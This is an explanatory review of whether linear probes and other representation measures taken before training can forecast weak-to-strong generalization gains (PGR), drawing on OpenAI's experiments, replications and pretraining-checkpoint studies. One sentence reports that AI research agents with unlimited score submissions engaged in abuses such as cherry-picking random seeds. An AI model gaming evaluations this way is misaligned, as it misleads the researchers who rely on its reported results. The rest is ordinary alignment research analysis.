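# Forecasting weak-to-strong generalization gains from representation measures before training

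## What a weak-to-strong experiment measures, and what counts as a forecast

In weak-to-strong generalization, a large model learns a task from a smaller model's imperfect answers and ends up better at the task than the smaller model, as often happens. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the experiment that produces this result as a stand-in for a problem that nobody can yet study directly. People train current AI systems partly by judging their outputs, but future systems may do work too complicated for people to judge reliably. If so, it will be important whether a system that learns from flawed judgements copies the flaws or avoids them. In the experiment, the small model takes the place of the human judge.

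The size of the effect varies by task. OpenAI's largest students closed about half of the gap to a fully supervised model on language benchmarks, but roughly a tenth of it on predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. So far, the only sure way to learn the size is to run the experiment. But grading the result requires correct answers, which nobody has in the situation the experiment simulates. Researchers therefore want a forecast, a value computed before training the large model on the small model's answers and meant to predict how the training will turn out. Most candidates come from the models' internal activations.

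### The protocol

The experiment starts from two pretrained models, one small and one large. Both have gone through general training on a large body of text or images, but not through training on the task in question; fine-tuning means continuing the training on that task. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and, among other tasks, 22 language benchmarks, which they recast as yes/no questions with balanced answers, so that guessing scores 50%. The steps for each task are these:

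1. Split the labelled data in half and fine-tune the small model on the first half with the true labels, i.e. the correct answers. The result is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor predict the answers for the second half. Its predictions are the weak labels. On the language benchmarks they were probabilities, so a label could be "70% yes"; for chess puzzles the weak label was the supervisor's single likeliest move.
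3. Fine-tune the large model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the true ones. The result is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model with true labels. This is the strong ceiling, and its score estimates what the large model can do when supervision is not the bottleneck.

Testing on a separate set with true labels then gives three scores. Without the split in step 1, the supervisor would label questions it was trained on. Its labels would be more accurate there than on new questions, so the student would learn from better labels than the supervisor can really provide. Later papers use the same procedure, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates it almost step for step.

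It is not obvious that the student should beat its supervisor, because training rewards it for agreeing with the supervisor, mistakes included. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), an essay that shares its title with OpenAI's paper, compares the student to someone who reads a textbook full of typos but knows the grammar well enough not to pick them up. The essay also predicts that the effect will vanish at some point as the gap between the models grows, because a strong enough student with enough labels can learn the supervisor's errors too. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that simply fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation if the data are infinite. The outcome therefore depends on the length of training and the amount of data as well as on the two models. On OpenAI's language benchmarks, stopping training at the best moment, which takes true labels to find, would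 have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap. A forecast that ignores the training recipe can't predict such differences.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual summary of the three scores is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A PGR of 0% means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 100% means training on weak labels worked as well as training on true ones.

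PGR is sensitive to noise because it divides by the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the strong ceiling's. With a gap of 20 points, an error of one point in the student's score moves PGR by five points. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling 62%, PGR is 50%, but an error of one point in the student's score changes it to 0 or 100%. On a test of 1,000 questions, sampling error alone is about one and a half points. Noise is amplified even when the gap is larger. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 77.5%, give or take 0.9 points, and a corresponding PGR of 42.1%, give or take 4.2.

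Guo and Yang (2024) ran the protocol on open models in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, and their results show how odd PGR values can be. On grade-school mathematics, the supervisor scored 11.6%, the student 9.2% and the ceiling 12.6%. On questions of everyday ethics, with a different pair of models, the supervisor scored 79.0%, the student 60.5% and the ceiling 86.5%. The first student fell 2.4 points below its supervisor and the second fell 18.5, yet both have a PGR of about −2.4. On a test of commonsense inference, the weak supervisor scored 89.4%, slightly above the ceiling of 89.1%. Guo and Yang rightly leave PGR blank there, because the student scored 86.6%, worse than both, and the formula would have given it a PGR of about +9.3.

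Students can also score above the ceiling. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models (models that predict human preferences), one method's students scored an average of 0.11 points above the ceiling when tested on the kind of data they had trained on. On a new kind of data, the same students scored 5.45 points below a model trained on that data with true labels. Weak supervision accounted for only 0.23 of those points. The rest came from the shift to new data, which also affected a model trained on true labels from the original data. Anyone who reports a PGR across domains therefore has to say which ceiling they used.

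### The student's error, the gain and PGR are different targets

In papers on this subject, predicting "weak-to-strong performance" can mean predicting the student's final error (or accuracy), its gain over the supervisor, or PGR. These measures can rank the same experiments differently. Burns and colleagues ran a small image-recognition test in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised two stronger networks that had learned from images without labels. The last two rows below are invented and show one student under two supervisors.

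| Weak supervisor and student | Weak | Student | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 57.8% |
| AlexNet, ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 41.5% |
| Invented, weaker supervisor | 60 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 50% |
| Invented, better supervisor | 74 | 77 | 80 | 3 | 50% |

ViT-B/8 has higher final accuracy and a larger gain than ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 has the higher PGR because the ViT had a much larger gap to recover. With a fixed supervisor, final accuracy and gain always rank students in the same order, since they differ by a constant. When the supervisor varies, the rankings can differ. In the invented rows, the weaker supervisor produces the larger gain but the worse student, at identical PGR. A measure that predicts gains well could therefore lead someone to choose the supervisor that produces the worse student.

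Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for students that consist of a linear layer on fixed features. A student can beat its own supervisor, beat the best available supervisor, or match a student trained on clean labels, and none of these results implies another. They also show that someone can have all the information needed to predict the gain and still lack the information needed to pick the supervisor whose student will have the lowest error, and vice versa.

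Papers also differ in the quantities they measure. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines PGR with excess risk, the error above the unavoidable minimum, whereas OpenAI used accuracy, and the two versions can give different values for the same models. The paper also divides the excess risk of the strong model trained directly on the weak supervisor's few true labels by the student's excess risk, a ratio that is closer to a practical decision. A ratio below 1 means that training directly on those labels gave a better model than going through the weak supervisor. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) analyses the mean squared difference between the predictions of the student and the ceiling. Under some conditions on the representations, the student's error is roughly this difference plus the ceiling's error. The difference can therefore be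 used in place of the student's error when the ceiling is nearly perfect or stays the same, but not when ceilings differ widely.

### Frozen representations, linear probes and kernel matrices

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The activations at a chosen layer, often the last one before the output, are the model's representation of that input. The representation is frozen if the network's weights are unchanged after pretraining.

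A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's frozen representations. It computes a weighted sum of a representation's coordinates and predicts "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Fitting one takes little compute because the large model has to process each input only once. If a probe reaches high accuracy, the representation encodes the concept in a form that a weighted sum can recover. This is one way to make precise the idea that a concept is salient to a model, i.e. easy to elicit from it.

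The kernel matrix describes the same representations through pairs of inputs. For $n$ inputs it is an $n \times n$ table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of the two representations, $h(x_i)^\top h(x_j)$. Take three inputs with the tiny representations (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The table is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the zero records that the first and third inputs have nothing in common as far as this model's features go. The table is useful for two reasons. If someone fits a linear layer with the usual penalty on large weights, its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's inner products with the training inputs, so inner products contain everything that the layer can use. And a small model with 500 coordinates and a large one with 5,000 give tables of the same size over the same inputs, which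 makes the two models comparable.

All of this bears on fine-tuning only if fine-tuning resembles fitting a linear layer. Where a researcher trains nothing but the last layer, the resemblance is exact: the features stay fixed and the output is a linear function of them. Burns and colleagues did replace the last layer of their language models with a new linear one, but then trained the whole network. Xue and colleagues give three reasons for using the linear picture anyway. Training a linear layer on fixed representations is common practice with large models. Their own experiments suggest that conclusions from the linear case carry over to fully fine-tuned language models. And fine-tuning changes the weights so little that a first-order approximation around the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ may describe it well:

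$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top (\theta - \theta_0)$$

This approximation is linear in the change of weights. Its features, however, are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, not the last-layer activations that most probes read, so it supports a linear model without showing that the activations are the right features for it. Li and Cai also need linearity in the labels, which means that training on the average of two label sets gives the average of the two students. Nonlinear fine-tuning breaks this property, and so does adjusting any setting to the labels. In its language experiments, OpenAI stopped training according to accuracy on the weak labels, which would break the property even for a linear layer.

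### Questions for any proposed forecast

The most basic question is which labels a measure needs. It may use true labels, weak labels or none. A measure that uses true labels suits someone with a small trusted set of answers and is no help where nobody can supply any. Doing without them has a price, which a line of algebra makes visible. Write $g$ for the supervisor's prediction, $s$ for the student's and $f$ for the true answer. The gain in mean squared error is

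$$\mathbb{E}[(g-f)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[g^2] - \mathbb{E}[s^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f(g-s)]$$

The two models' predictions determine the first two terms on the right. The third depends on how the true answers line up with the part of the supervisor's predictions that the student did not learn, which can't be determined from unlabelled data. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical inputs, supervisors and students, where the gain is −1 in one and +3 in the other. Any label-free forecast of the gain therefore rests on an assumption about the third term, stated or not.

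A forecast in the strict sense must also be available before the student is trained. Misfit, the trained student's error against the weak labels, can only be measured afterward, though it can help explain a gain or choose among trained students. The distinction is slightly less clear for linear students, because fitting one takes so little computation that it could serve as a trial run for full fine-tuning.

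Studies also differ in their target (final error, gain or PGR) and in what they vary to test the measure, which can be supervisors, students, tasks or checkpoints (snapshots of one model saved during pretraining). *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) varies checkpoints and correlates probe accuracy with student accuracy over the first 50. Both rise steeply early in pretraining, as do many other properties of a model, so the correlation doesn't show whether probe accuracy could be used to choose between two finished models.

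Many such tests report Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank and measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It ignores the size of the differences, so a measure can score perfectly without predicting how large any gain will be. A perfect score is also easy to get by chance when there are few models. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) finds a perfect rank correlation over four checkpoints and gives the chance probability as 1 in 24, because four models can be ordered in 24 ways. A researcher who tried ten unrelated measures on four models would see at least one perfect score about a third of the time.

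Within a single family of models, a high value may mean only that the measure grows with model size, and the order of the models may change with the task. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compared how the same checkpoints generalized on pairs of datasets and found that the correlation was usually low, though higher for larger models. Weak-to-strong training methods can also work less well in new settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a method, found by AI agents, that reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

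A measure should also predict the gain better than readily available quantities, above all model size and the weak supervisor's accuracy. A supervisor close to the ceiling leaves little room for gain, so its accuracy already predicts part of the outcome. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.85 between supervisor-student similarity and the gain, which weakens to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models.

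Finally, researchers must choose the layer, the regularization strength and perhaps the number of components to keep, and it makes a large difference whether they do so before or after seeing the outcomes. Burns and colleagues kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of all tuning. By contrast, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let their agents submit answers for scoring without limit in the Anthropic experiment, and their technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, lists cherry-picking random seeds among the resulting abuses. Outside weak-to-strong work, *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tests probes in the right order, training them on an early checkpoint to predict the model's performance and scoring them on later ones. On Apertus-8B, an open model, a probe fitted at 400,000 training steps reached an AUROC (where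 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. A probe of a different design, tested on another model family, dropped from 0.67 to 0.56 on future checkpoints.

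## Linear probes before and after weak supervision in OpenAI's 2023 experiments

The idea that a model's representations could indicate how well weak supervision will work goes back to December 2023, when Burns and colleagues suggested that student models outperform their weaker supervisors partly because of salience, meaning how clearly the student already represents the task. If a large model represents a task clearly, the weak labels only need to identify the task, and many of their errors do little harm. The team fitted linear probes to a large model before and after fine-tuning it on weak labels, and found that the fine-tuning made the true answers easier to read from the model's activations. This complicates any forecast that relies on a probe fitted before training.

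### PGR on language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The largest model in the study used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On the 22 language benchmarks, PGR was above 20% even across the widest gaps between supervisor and student. It rose with the size of either the supervisor or the student, and often exceeded 50% for the largest students.

For chess, the supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on 50,000 others, and each model was scored on how often it found the right first move in 5,000 test puzzles. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% for some supervisor-student pairs of similar size. With a fixed supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose. In reward modelling, which involves predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies, PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when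 the two models were close in size.

The salience explanation fits the chess results poorly. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, and the larger models were better at the puzzles without any fine-tuning, yet they recovered less of the gap. Some students with much weaker supervisors scored below the same model without fine-tuning. A forecast for chess therefore has to be judged against the simple alternative of using the strong model as it is.

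Changes to the training recipe could matter more than the choice of stopping point. Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two models were close in size, the added term made results slightly worse.

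### The probe experiment

On a subset of the language tasks, the team compared five ways of training the same strong model. The probes were logistic regressions on the model's activations just before the output layer. The accuracies are averages over tasks.

| What the researchers trained | Labels | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on the pretrained model | weak | below 72% |
| Linear probe on the pretrained model | true | 72% |
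| Whole model (the strong student) | weak | below 78% |
| Whole model, then a new linear probe on its activations | weak, then true | 78% |
| Whole model (the strong ceiling) | true | 82% |

The probe on the pretrained model and the strong ceiling both used true labels, but the probe's accuracy was 10 points lower on average. So the pretrained model's last activations don't encode the answers to most of these tasks in a fully linear form, and fine-tuning can reach accuracy that the probe can't. Using the probe to estimate the ceiling would therefore have underestimated it.

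The 78% is the more surprising number because the model was fine-tuned only on weak labels. The true labels served only to fit a probe afterward, on the model's frozen activations. That probe closed 6 of the 10 points between the first probe (72%) and the ceiling (82%), so fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the correct answers more linearly readable. A likely reason is that most weak labels are correct, so the changes that help the model fit them mostly also help it separate true from false.

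The student scored noticeably below 78%. In the language experiments its output layer was also linear, so the student and the 78% model both compute weighted sums of the same activations, with the student's weights fitted to weak labels and the other model's to true ones. The student's last layer had therefore learned some of the supervisor's errors, while the activations below it still supported better answers. Burns and colleagues connect this to earlier work on spurious cues, in which models fine-tuned on biased data gave very biased outputs but still represented the intended concept well.

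*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a similar separation between what a model answers and what its activations contain. The models in that study answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make errors when "Bob" does. The researchers trained a linear probe only on Alice's examples and applied it to Bob's. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, the researchers could check whether the probe followed Alice's correct answers or Bob's wrong ones. They took the results as evidence that the models represent the truth independently of whose answers they are giving. This supports using probes to read out existing knowledge, but the study involves no weak supervisor and no gain to predict.

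### What the change of representation does to a forecast

A forecaster has to fit the probe before weak fine-tuning, when probe accuracy averages 72%. Fine-tuning then changes the student's activations, and whether this spoils the forecast depends on how evenly probe accuracy improves across tasks. If accuracy rose by six points on every task, the early probe would still rank the tasks correctly. The ranking could be wrong if the tasks with poor probes improved the most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy rises from 75% to 77% on one task and from 65% to 79% on another. The early probe would rank the first task higher, although the second ends up with the better representation. The paper reports averages over groups of tasks, which can't distinguish these cases.

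Probing only after weak fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem, because the student already exists by then and anyone with the true labels for the second probe can use them to score the student directly.

A small change in weights can rearrange the last layer's activations even while a linear model in the gradients still describes the training well. The probe's six-point improvement therefore counts more against forecasts from last-layer activations than against the linear account of fine-tuning that Xue and colleagues defend.

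There is also some evidence in favour of using linear probes for low-compute trials. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues froze both the supervisor and the student and trained only linear classifiers on them. Accuracy was lower than with full fine-tuning, but the trends with model size looked similar, and they used this setting to try out ideas quickly. However, they compared the two settings only by plotting curves and did not report a correlation between the gains. They also tried fitting a probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model, which is meant to keep fine-tuning from damaging the pretrained representation, but it gave no improvement.

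*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a case where the features change during training. The strong model is a two-layer network, and each task depends on the input through a single direction in a $d$-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the target direction down to an $s$-dimensional subspace, but has not identified the direction itself. Awano and Suzuki prove that training on a specialized weak model's outputs finds the direction with on the order of $s^{3/2}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, however large $d$ is. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $s = 100$, that is roughly 1,000 samples, compared with roughly 10,000 for any method that lacks the subspace.

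In this model, the neurons for the target task start in random directions within the subspace, so their initial overlap with the target is only about $1/\sqrt{s}$, or 0.1 in the example. After training, a fixed share of them have an overlap close to 1. A measurement before training would look unpromising, but it is still informative because it depends on $s$.

The theorem explains elicitation better than it explains the gain. It assumes that the supervisor's error is already small, at most of order $1/\sqrt{s}$, and the error bound it guarantees for the student is no lower than the supervisor's own error. The paper's experiments use only synthetic data.

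### How students disagree with their supervisors

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often clearly higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they share the same wrong answer on at least 10%.

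Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, and the decline was steepest on questions the supervisor got wrong. This seems odd, because a larger model has more capacity to copy and the training rewards copying. The OpenAI team tentatively suggests that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models when fine-tuning data are limited. The confidence term reduced agreement further, mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the cases where the term worked best, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

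On a yes/no task, the gain is the share of questions where the student corrects the supervisor minus the share where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. With a 70% accurate supervisor and 20% disagreement, the student scores 90% if every disagreement is a correction and 50% if none is. The disagreement rate therefore limits the gain but doesn't determine it, although *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives conditions under which it does measure the gain. All these agreement figures come from trained students, so they aren't forecasts.

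### Supervisors with the same accuracy and different errors

If larger students outperform their supervisors because they can't easily copy the supervisors' errors, then the type of error should matter as much as the number. The team first tested this with linear probes on a mid-sized model's representations of SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained supervisors on only the first $k$ coordinates of the representation, using 10,000 examples, and had them label 13,000 more. The student had all the coordinates, so it could reproduce any of these supervisors exactly. It improved very little on its supervisor, and it agreed with the weak labels far more often than those labels were correct.

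Next, they replaced these weak labels with true labels and randomly flipped enough of them to keep the accuracy the same. No student can predict random flips, and this time the student scored well above the accuracy of its labels. In a third version, they added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 coordinates. The student averaged out the noise but kept the systematic errors, so it recovered only about the accuracy the supervisor had before the noise was added.

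A second set of experiments used full fine-tuning on several language datasets. For each dataset, the team made five sets of artificial labels with the same error rate as the real weak supervisor, by flipping true labels according to different rules:

- at random;
- on the longest prompts;
- on the shortest prompts;
- on the questions where the strong ceiling was least confident;
- on the questions where the strong ceiling was most confidently right.

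PGR varied greatly across these label sets and the real weak labels. With real weak labels, students often generalized well at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. They learned the errors much faster when these were on the longest prompts, because that pattern is easy to learn. With random errors, performance often kept improving throughout training.

The accuracy of a probe fitted on true labels can't forecast the different outcomes of the six label sets on a dataset, because it depends only on the strong model, the inputs and the true labels, which are the same for all six. The supervisor's accuracy is also the same, so adding it doesn't help. A measure that uses the weak labels can distinguish the six sets, but it is hard to interpret. If a 70% accurate supervisor makes random errors, even a perfect student matches only about 70% of the weak labels, but if the errors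 are easy to learn, a student could match nearly all of the weak labels. Weak labels that are very easy to predict from the strong model's representation can therefore be a bad sign.

It is unclear how often this matters with real supervisors. The artificial errors are extreme, and Burns and colleagues call random noise a poor stand-in for human error. Two real weak models of equal accuracy may make fairly similar errors, in which case a score that doesn't account for their errors could still work tolerably well.

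In the most extreme test, the team kept the same weak supervisor but added a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked the model what it thought. The model then needed no skill to copy the supervisor. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. The strong model presumably knew as much about the questions as before, so a low gain does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge. The team worries that future models will be very good at predicting what people say, which would make human errors similarly easy to copy.

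A strong model's ability to imitate its supervisor doesn't always rule out a gain, however. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) describes a theoretical setting where the strong model can represent the weak model completely and the weak labels are barely better than guessing. With enough weak labels, the strong model still learns the true task almost perfectly, but it does no better than chance if it trains directly on the few true labels that the supervisor had. The outcome in that setting depends on the number of weak labels, which a probe on a fixed sample would not capture.

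### Task salience and PGR in later work

Burns and colleagues did not test whether probe accuracy predicts PGR. To do so, they would have had to fit a probe on true labels for each task before weak fine-tuning, then check whether tasks with more accurate probes had higher PGR. Their probe comparison covers only language tasks, so it can't show whether reward modelling did badly because the models represent preferences less clearly. The paper lists as open questions why language tasks and reward modelling differ, how to define salience well, and whether the student's error can be estimated without any labels.

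The team came closest to testing the salience account in reward modelling, where they first fine-tuned the large model to generate the conversations in the dataset, without using any preference labels. This was meant to make the task more salient. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even against a ceiling model that had received the same fine-tuning. The result fits the salience account, but the paper does not report probe accuracy before and after this step. Some of the replies also came from humans or stronger models, so they may have leaked information about what a good reply looks like.

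EleutherAI's replication on open models casts some doubt on frozen probes as a substitute for fine-tuning. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, and PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets that left any room for improvement. EleutherAI also fitted probes on the weak labels, using activations from the middle of the strong model. Some probes were logistic regressions, and others gave each input the most common label among its 50 nearest neighbours. EleutherAI tried the probes as predictors, as filters to remove suspicious labels, and as a source of new labels for the student. All three uses did worse overall than plain weak fine-tuning, although a probe occasionally beat the student on a single dataset. The results in OpenAI's appendix are more encouraging, but the supervisors there were also linear classifiers, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. EleutherAI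 didn't compare the accuracy of true-label probes with PGR either.

EleutherAI suggests that plain weak fine-tuning may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. Failed interventions are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and EleutherAI acknowledges that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

The clearest evidence that existing knowledge matters comes from the AI agents of Wen and colleagues. One method the agents found relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before fine-tuning. It carried over from chat preferences to mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker. The trial on a production model also failed, because the base model's preferences between two replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited these preferences the wrong way, since they tried only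 a forced choice between "A" and "B". If so, a low salience measurement may reflect the prompt more than the model. These methods were also designed to use the model's prior predictions, and plain weak fine-tuning may depend on them less.

Some work tries to separate eliciting what a model already knows from teaching it something new. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) uses OpenAI's yes/no language tasks to study how to spend a fixed labelling budget. It finds one regime where more labels help most, another where better labels help most, and a third where a mixture works better than either alone. This tradeoff is affected by the model's existing capabilities, so the same weak labels may help one student more than another.

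In OpenAI's paper, the largest models did about as well on many language tasks with five worked examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning on true labels, which suggests that they mostly knew those tasks already. In chess, models fine-tuned only on easy puzzles with correct answers improved on average, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than without fine-tuning. A probe on the pretrained model has a reasonable chance of forecasting outcomes on tasks the model mostly knows, but it may detect little when training has to build the skill. Pretraining checkpoints, like those in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a way to track a model as it goes from lacking a skill to having it.

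## Probe accuracy and weak-to-strong accuracy across pretraining checkpoints

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Wei Yao and colleagues, is perhaps the most direct test of a probe as a predictor. They ran the weak-to-strong protocol on hundreds of pretraining checkpoints and fitted a linear probe to each. Checkpoints with more accurate probes produced more accurate students, with an R² of up to 0.90 (R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit on probe accuracy accounts for). They suggest that such measurements could eventually help predict, before fine-tuning, whether weak supervision will work.

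However, the correlation covers only early pretraining, and the student seems to have been little more than another probe, trained on weak labels instead of true ones.

### The experiment

The strong models were Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, two open language models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The experiments used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The weak supervisors were smaller models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B.

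Both tasks were reward modelling, where OpenAI's students had recovered little of the performance gap. HH-RLHF contains human preferences about how helpful a reply is, and CAI-Harmless covers harmlessness. Each example pairs a user's message with a preferred and a rejected reply. For each dataset, the team set aside 4,000 examples with true labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 16, for 250 updates, and the team averaged the students' results over five random seeds.

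The team recorded each layer's activations at the last token of the text, trained a linear probe to predict the true labels on four fifths of the examples, and tested it on the rest. The analysis concentrates on the final layer because it combines information from the whole context. This reason doesn't depend on the outcomes, so the correlations aren't inflated by choosing whichever layer happened to fit best.

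Students trained from the earliest checkpoints did badly. For Pythia, weak-to-strong generalization was essentially absent for about the first 15 checkpoints. Student accuracy then rose above the supervisor's and levelled off, though it kept fluctuating. Probe accuracy followed a similar curve.

According to the paper, the student accuracies come from a linear head on a frozen backbone. The student and the probe would then both be linear classifiers on the same model's fixed features, so it would be unsurprising for their accuracies to rise together. Freezing the backbone also prevents the change in representation that raised probe accuracy from 72% to 78% in OpenAI's experiments, so these results can't show whether an early probe forecasts the result of full fine-tuning. The paper is not entirely clear that the backbone was frozen, since it also describes weak-to-strong training as a nonlinear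 kind of probing. If the team trained the whole network, the correlation is more impressive.

### The size of the correlations

The correlations cover the first 50 checkpoints of each model. The team also tested a simpler predictor, evaluation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Its Spearman correlations are negative because a lower loss is better.

| Model and dataset | Probe R² | Probe Spearman | Probe p-value | Loss R² | Loss Spearman |
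| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.60 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.37 | −0.51 |
| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.76 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.26 | −0.62 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.66 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.45 | −0.49 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.39 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.35 | −0.47 |

The team concludes that the probe is substantially more predictive than the loss. That is true for Pythia, especially on CAI-Harmless, but for OLMo the two are about equally predictive. There, the loss has a marginally higher R² on HH-RLHF and ranks the checkpoints slightly better on CAI-Harmless.

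In three of the four rows, R² is higher than the Spearman correlation would suggest. On CAI-Harmless, OLMo's R² of 0.56 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.75, but the Spearman correlation is 0.39. A handful of very poor early checkpoints could produce this pattern. As an invented example, suppose 10 of 50 checkpoints score 52% on both measures, and the other 40 average 65% on both, with a spread of about two points and no relation between the two scores. R² would be about 0.8 and the Spearman correlation about 0.5, although probe accuracy would not predict the order of the 40 better checkpoints.

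The p-values are also much too small. They match the standard formula for 50 independent observations, but neighbouring checkpoints of one training run are nearly the same model. If the 50 checkpoints carried as much information as ten independent ones, the p-value in the last row would rise from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 0.01. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, handles this problem by computing a correlation within each run and treating each run as one independent unit. By that standard, the Pythia and OLMo results have a sample size of two.

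### Accuracy, gain and PGR

The weak supervisor was the same for every checkpoint of the strong model, so probe accuracy correlates with the gain exactly as it does with weak-to-strong accuracy. But PGR also depends on the strong ceiling, which changes from checkpoint to checkpoint.

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%. At one checkpoint the ceiling is 66% and the student scores 64%, a PGR of 67%. At a later checkpoint the ceiling is 72% and the student scores 67%. The student's accuracy and its gain over the supervisor have both risen, but PGR has fallen to 58%. Very early in pretraining, the ceiling can be below the supervisor's accuracy, which makes PGR meaningless.

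If the backbone was frozen, the probe is itself almost a strong ceiling, because it is a linear classifier fitted to true labels on the same features. The correlation then means that students do better where the ceiling is higher. This is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling a student will close, which is harder to forecast. Because the supervisor was fixed, the experiment also provides no evidence about choosing between supervisors.

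### Training time as a confounder

The number of training steps could explain the whole correlation, since pretraining improves both the linear readability of preferences and the student's accuracy. Pythia's checkpoints make this more likely because they are crowded at the start of the run. Eleven of the 154 come from the first 512 steps, starting with the randomly initialized model, and the rest come every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The first 50 therefore end at step 39,000, a little over a quarter of the way through. OLMo's series continues to the 962nd checkpoint, so its first 50 cover roughly the first twentieth of the run if the spacing is even.

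A standard check for a common time trend is to fit each curve to training time and correlate the residuals, as *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* does. It tries linear, quadratic and logarithmic trends, and for its language-model runs it also correlates the changes between checkpoints. A logarithmic trend would suit Pythia, given how its early checkpoints are spaced. If checkpoints with unusually good probes for their stage of training also produced unusually good students, the probe would add information beyond the step count.

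Comparing a predictor with basic training variables can change the verdict on it. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tests a score meant to predict how strongly a small disturbance affects later training. Across ten checkpoints, the score's correlation with the final effect was 0.640, compared with 0.984 for the learning rate and 0.979 for the size of the weight updates. After controlling for both variables, the score had a partial correlation of 0.692 with the growth of the disturbance, but with so few checkpoints the p-value was 0.057.

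The comparison with evaluation loss partly substitutes for such a control, because loss also tracks general progress. For Pythia, the probe's large advantage over loss suggests that the probe measures something more specific to the task. The advantage could also reflect timing, since loss falls fastest at the very start of pretraining, while preference probes and students may both improve somewhat later for the same underlying reason.

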